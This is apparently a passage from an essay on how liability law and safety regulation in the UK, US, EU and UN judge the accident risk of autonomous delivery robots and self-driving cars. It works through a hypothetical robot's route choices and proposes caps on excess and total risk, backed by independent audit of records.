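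That can be very expensive for someone without the manufacturer's simulator. California eased the burden in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that became unstable on sloping ground. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, covers software and lets courts presume a defect when a company fails to disclose relevant evidence. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so a European claimant need not always propose another design.

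### Inevitable accident

A defendant may answer that nobody could have prevented the accident. In *The Marpesia* (1872), a ship collision case, the Privy Council treated an accident as inevitable if ordinary care, caution and maritime skill could not have prevented it. This is much easier to show than that avoiding the accident was physically impossible. If the robot has an accident on the road, a court may call it inevitable because a careful operator would also have taken the road, even though the tunnel would have halved the risk.

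*The Merchant Prince* (1892) shows how hard the defence can be to prove. After its steering jammed in the Mersey, a ship ran into an anchored vessel. The ship's owners lost because they should have known that the new steering chain might stretch, and could have prepared for it. The collision was unavoidable once the steering jammed, so the result depended on the court considering what the owners could have done earlier.

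One of the judges, Lord Justice Fry, set out two ways to prove the defence. The defendant can identify the cause and show that its result was inevitable, or list every possible cause and show the same for each. The second way works like the bounds that Lally and colleagues calculate across all compatible causal models. For example, a bridge accident might have been caused by wind, which would also have closed the road, or by ice, which the robot could have steered round. In that case, the defence fails unless the owner can rule out the ice.

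In *Butigan v. Yellow Cab* (1958), California's Supreme Court told trial judges to stop instructing juries on "unavoidable accident". It reasoned that the phrase only denies negligence, but jurors may mistake it for a separate issue. A robotaxi company that calls a collision unavoidable is open to the same objection.

### Risk that the deployer chose to impose

None of these rules is easy to apply to the second delivery robot, which works in a district where every route carries the same 10% risk of an accident. It drives as well as anyone could and still has 100 accidents in a thousand trips. There is no responsibility gap, because the company that sent it there could have guaranteed that no accident happened if it had kept the robot at the depot.

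Negligence law can apply to the company's decision. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on a road outside the ground. Balls had reached that road only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords decided that the club could reasonably ignore such a small risk. But Lord Reid said that if a club cannot play somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there. A 10% risk of an accident on every trip is substantial, unless the accidents are trivial or the deliveries are very important.

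*Strict liability* goes further and makes a company pay even if it was reasonable to operate. As the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1980, a negligence rule gives people a reason to take care when they act, but no reason to act less often, because careful people don't pay for the accidents that remain. In the dangerous district, those accidents cost $10 a trip. If a delivery is worth $6 to the company, it will make the trip under a negligence rule that covers only the robot's driving, but not under strict liability. If the delivery is worth $50, the company will still make the trip under strict liability and compensate the people it injures.

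US courts reserve strict liability of this kind mostly for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. An activity qualifies if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use. Robot delivery in the 10% district arguably meets the first condition, but it will stop meeting the second if delivery robots become common.

Britain has a broader rule for self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The injured person does not have to prove that the driving policy was worse than a baseline. The insurer and the manufacturer, who have more money and better access to the data, can dispute that later.

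### Unreasonable risk and reasonable practicability

Safety standards apply before anyone is hurt. They often use the phrases "absence of unreasonable risk", which Roy-Singh and colleagues associate with the United States and European Union, and "as low as reasonably practicable", which they associate with the United Kingdom.

*Absence of unreasonable risk* doesn't specify a baseline for comparison, so someone has to supply one. The US vehicle safety statute protects the public from unreasonable risk of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, but sets no numerical limit. ISO 26262, an international standard for electronic systems in cars, defines unreasonable risk as risk that people would judge unacceptable in the context under prevailing moral ideas. The draft global rule on automated driving pairs freedom from unreasonable risk with a comparison to a competent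 and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

The standard *as low as reasonably practicable* starts from the best achievable policy and allows a departure only for a good enough reason. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may leave the risk in place only if it can prove that this sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

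This can require more than Hand's formula. Taking the tunnel instead of the road costs $7 and prevents $2 of harm, a ratio of 3.5. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has not set the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but its guidance mentions factors from 2 to 10, with higher factors for greater risks to the public. The robot may take the road if the factor is 3 but must take the tunnel if it is 10, in which case a robot on the bridge has 8 points of excess risk instead of 6.

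If nobody considered keeping the robot at the depot, a test of practicability alone would still allow it to operate in the 10% district. The Executive's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) adds an upper limit. It suggests that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, is usually intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it. Below that limit, the operator must still reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

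### The United Nations regulation

UN Regulation 157 covers only lane-keeping systems. A draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185, would cover automated driving systems in general. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), the draft requires an automated system to be at least as safe as a careful, competent human driver. The robot on the bridge would have 6 points of excess risk by that standard, though the regulation might not apply to it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups think delivery robots may need a vehicle category in future.

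The draft relies less on pass-or-fail tests than Regulation 157 does. A manufacturer must have a safety management system, monitor the driving system once it is on the road, and produce a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. This approach covers many more situations than Regulation 157's three kinds of motorway conflict, but it leaves more of the scenario selection and modeling of the careful driver to the manufacturer.

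The regulation is not yet in force. Governments voted for it in Geneva on 24 June 2026, and a United Nations (2026) legal notice of 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect about a month after the vote.

### The UK Act

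The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims, which use different baselines. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer than they would be without the vehicles.

Both standards are needed because a robot can meet one and fail the other. In the 10% district, a careful courier would fail as often as the robot, so the robot meets the accountability standard. But if the parcel would otherwise have stayed at the depot, sending the robot makes the district more dangerous and fails the safety standard. The reverse happens on the original routes if the robot replaces couriers who would have raced across the bridge with a 15% chance of an accident. The robot improves safety by crossing at 10%, but its risk is still 6 percentage points higher than a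 careful courier's.

The Department for Transport's draft statement, published on 17 June 2026, sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers rather than higher, partly because nobody had defined a higher standard and partly to match the UN draft. The department decided against a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions, because British fleets will be too small for statistically significant results in the near future, collision rates vary between types of road, and some police data are unreliable.

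Lack of data is a serious obstacle to setting a target for deaths. Koopman and Widen give the British rate as one death per 192 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths would have to drive about 575 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That is more than twice the distance Waymo had driven without a human driver by mid-2026. Lack of data is a weaker reason for having no target for injuries, which are far more common.

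The draft instead lists ten principles about behavior. Vehicles should predict hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. The principle on hazards covers choices made before a danger appears, such as the approach speed in Santa Monica. Any human drivers used for comparison should be unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding, and drive in comparable places. This excludes drunk and distracted drivers, whose inclusion would make a positive risk balance easier to achieve.

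"Careful and competent" is still vague. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete version for lane-keeping systems that defines the careful driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

The department also expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to make the roads safer overall. They may not if they add traffic, so meeting the behavioral principles cannot by itself show that the second aim of safer roads has been met. Ministers will have to check this through the annual monitoring the Act requires.

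According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the consultation closed on 9 September 2026. The government does not appear to have published a final statement by early December. The Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

### US federal rules

The United States has no federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) records that the agency began work on one in March 2026. By law, a federal vehicle standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. A requirement to "drive like a careful person" is therefore unlikely to be enough, and the agency will have to turn it into specific tests with stated results.

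An entry in the US government's regulatory agenda, on the Office of Management and Budget website, describes a plan to identify and test "behavioral competencies" and to find metrics that predict and track safety outcomes. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency responsible for the plan, wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle complies. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* repeated the promise of competency standards in September.

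A fixed test gives manufacturers certainty, but it checks only the situations in it, so a company can pass by preparing its vehicles for those situations even if they drive badly elsewhere. ICAO accepted a similar limit when it fixed the simulated encounters for collision alarms, but aircraft encounters are much less varied than city traffic.

Existing federal law already makes two comparisons. A manufacturer can seek an exemption for a vehicle that doesn't meet every standard, such as one with no brake pedal. One of the four grounds for an exemption is that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as nonexempt vehicles. For a driverless vehicle, overall safety presumably has to include how the software drives, so the natural baseline is an ordinary vehicle with an ordinary driver. The robot on the bridge would pass a comparison of this kind if couriers average a 10.6% risk, as in the earlier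 example.

Recalls work differently because they target a particular fault. Claims Journal reports that Waymo recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway service after some drove through construction zones at speed. The company's low injury rate did not make that fault acceptable. Koopman and Widen's hypothetical cases show why a regulator might insist on fixing a particular fault even when overall harm is low. In one, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death happens because an automated car rolled through a stop sign.

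### The rules applied to the bridge

With the prices above, the rules give these answers for the first delivery robot. Vehicle rules apply only by analogy.

| Rule | Baseline | Excess risk of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careful operator, by road | 6 points |
| Defective design | Reasonable alternative design, by road | 6 points |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Road or tunnel, depending on the factor | 6 or 8 points |
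| Draft UN regulation | Competent and careful driver, by road | 6 points |
| UK Act, effect on road safety | Parcel stays at the depot | 10 points |
| UK Act, effect on road safety | Courier races across the bridge | −5 points |
| US exemption | Average courier | −0.6 points |

For the robot in the 10% district, every row based on a better route gives zero.

### Capping excess risk and total risk

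A standard could limit excess risk, total risk or both. Suppose a regulator allows a delivery robot at most 3 percentage points of excess risk over the best route, or a total risk of at most 5%. On a quiet campus where the best route fails 0.1% of the time, a robot cuts across a car park and fails 4% of the time. It would meet the limit on total risk but not the limit on excess risk, because its failure rate is 3.9 points above that of the best route.

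| Robot | Lowest achievable risk | Actual risk | Excess | Excess cap (3 points) | Total cap (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, by bridge | 2% | 10% | 8 points | Fails | Fails |
| City, by road | 2% | 4% | 2 points | Passes | Passes |
| Dangerous district | 10% | 10% | 0 points | Passes | Fails |
| Quiet campus | 0.1% | 4% | 3.9 points | Fails | Passes |

If the regulator used only the excess cap, it would approve the robot in the dangerous district, which has 100 accidents in a thousand trips. If it used only the total cap, it would approve the campus robot, which has 40 accidents in a thousand trips when a better policy would have one. Using both caps stops both robots and still allows a careful delivery by road.

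If u is the lowest achievable risk, the two caps together require

risk ≤ the smaller of 5% and u + 3 points.

When u, the risk built into the environment, is below 2%, the excess cap sets the limit. When u is between 2% and 5%, the total cap sets it. Above 5%, no policy qualifies, so the robot has to stay out.

The excess cap also needs a stated baseline. If the developer could choose the average courier as the baseline, the bridge would have an excess risk of −0.6 points and pass the excess cap. If the baseline were the depot, excess risk would equal total risk and no longer measure carelessness. If the baseline is the best delivery route, the standard must specify which routes the robot may use, what it can observe and when its choices begin to count. Leaving the tunnel out of the model raises u from 2% to 4%, so the excess cap would allow a total risk of 7% instead of 5%. The total cap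 would still limit risk to 5%, because it doesn't depend on the model.

An allowance of three percentage points above the lowest achievable risk is generous in a safe place. On the campus it permits a risk of 3.1%, which is 31 times the lowest achievable. A limit of twice the lowest achievable risk would allow only 0.2% there, and would still allow the road in the city. But where the best policy fails once in a million trips, that limit would forbid a policy that fails three times in a million, even if removing the difference were extremely expensive. Reasonable practicability handles such cases better because it takes the cost into account.

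A harder objection to the total cap is that it can forbid a trip that reduces risk. If the parcel for the dangerous district contains urgent medicine, leaving it at the depot gives the patient a 20% chance of serious harm, and delivering it cuts this to 10%. A 5% cap would still forbid the trip. A regulator could allow an exception where the delivery reduces total harm, much like the UK Act's second aim. The regulator would then have to consider who bears the risk, since a patient may accept a danger that a pedestrian on the route would not. The cap also applies to each trip, so total harm can still grow with the number of deliveries. The Health and Safety Executive's limits avoid this for any one person because they cap that person's risk per year.

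*Ten Times Safer*, from the newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes another pair of limits for automated cars. Its "Gain" test requires roughly a tenfold improvement overall, and its "Guard" test forbids worse performance than human drivers in any operating domain (the places and conditions a system is meant to work in). The Guard test prevents a company from hiding bad results in one neighborhood behind a good average. By Waymo's own figures, its cars fall short of a tenfold improvement for injuries overall but exceed it for serious injuries, a category with very few crashes.

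Even a domain can be too broad a category, because a good result for a whole city could hide poor behavior around stopped school buses. Koopman thinks the available data suggest that Waymo's cars are perhaps ten times worse than people at responding to these buses, while Waymo says its cars are better. Both tests use human drivers as the baseline, so neither measures how much risk the car could still have avoided.

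### Records that outsiders need

A cap on excess risk works only if someone other than the developer can check the excess. Checking each part of the calculation requires different records.

| What to check | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Total risk | Every trip, including the safe ones, with place, time, conditions and software version |
| Lowest achievable risk | The permitted policies, the model of the environment and failure rates for options the agent rarely takes |
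| The agent's choices | What it observed and did, starting well before any danger appeared |
| The cause of one accident | Conditions on the alternatives at the time, such as traffic on the road and wind on the bridge |
| The decision to deploy | Who approved the place, what risk they expected and what would have happened otherwise |

From mid-June to the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. Such reports can reveal faults, and the agency's follow-up with companies had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. But without the miles driven, crash reports don't give a failure probability. In 2025 the agency also stopped collecting reports on some types of crash that rarely led to follow-up or in which the automation probably contributed little. That saves work, but the crashes have already been sorted by cause before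 outsiders can count them.

UN News reports that the UN regulation will require a data storage system in each vehicle, with safety records available for oversight. Draft guidance described by GlobalAutoRegs includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. A threshold makes sense for urgent warnings, but the regulator also needs a sample of ordinary trips, including those that ended safely, to measure excess risk.

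Simulated baselines are harder to check than crash counts. Roy-Singh and colleagues built their models of human responses partly from Nuro's private driving logs. To recalculate their results for Nuro's test driving, an outsider needs the logs, the simulator, the response models and the version of the software.

A company could give these to an independent assessor without publishing them. The assessor would choose new scenarios, run the agent and the baseline on the same random draws, and check how much the answer changes under other plausible models. For a small model, the certificates developed by Chatterjee and colleagues let the assessor verify the calculation of the lowest achievable risk without trusting the developer's software. The certificates cannot show that the model includes the tunnel, so the assessor also has to inspect the list of routes.

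Some organizations already ask for outside review. The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Operations Regulator Safety Approval Checklist* (2025) includes the question of whether qualified independent auditors have passed the company's safety case. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June 2026 NHTSA, the US federal regulator, withdrew a proposed voluntary program with independent assessors. Industry groups had complained about the reporting burden, and the agency expected few companies to join. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the program to be mandatory. Its case is strong, because a company with safety problems to hide has little reason to volunteer.

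The records needed to explain an accident can also be missing. Under Lord Justice Fry's rule in *The Merchant Prince*, an operator that has lost the robot's log must rule out every cause it could have prevented before it can call the accident inevitable, so it gains nothing from the loss.
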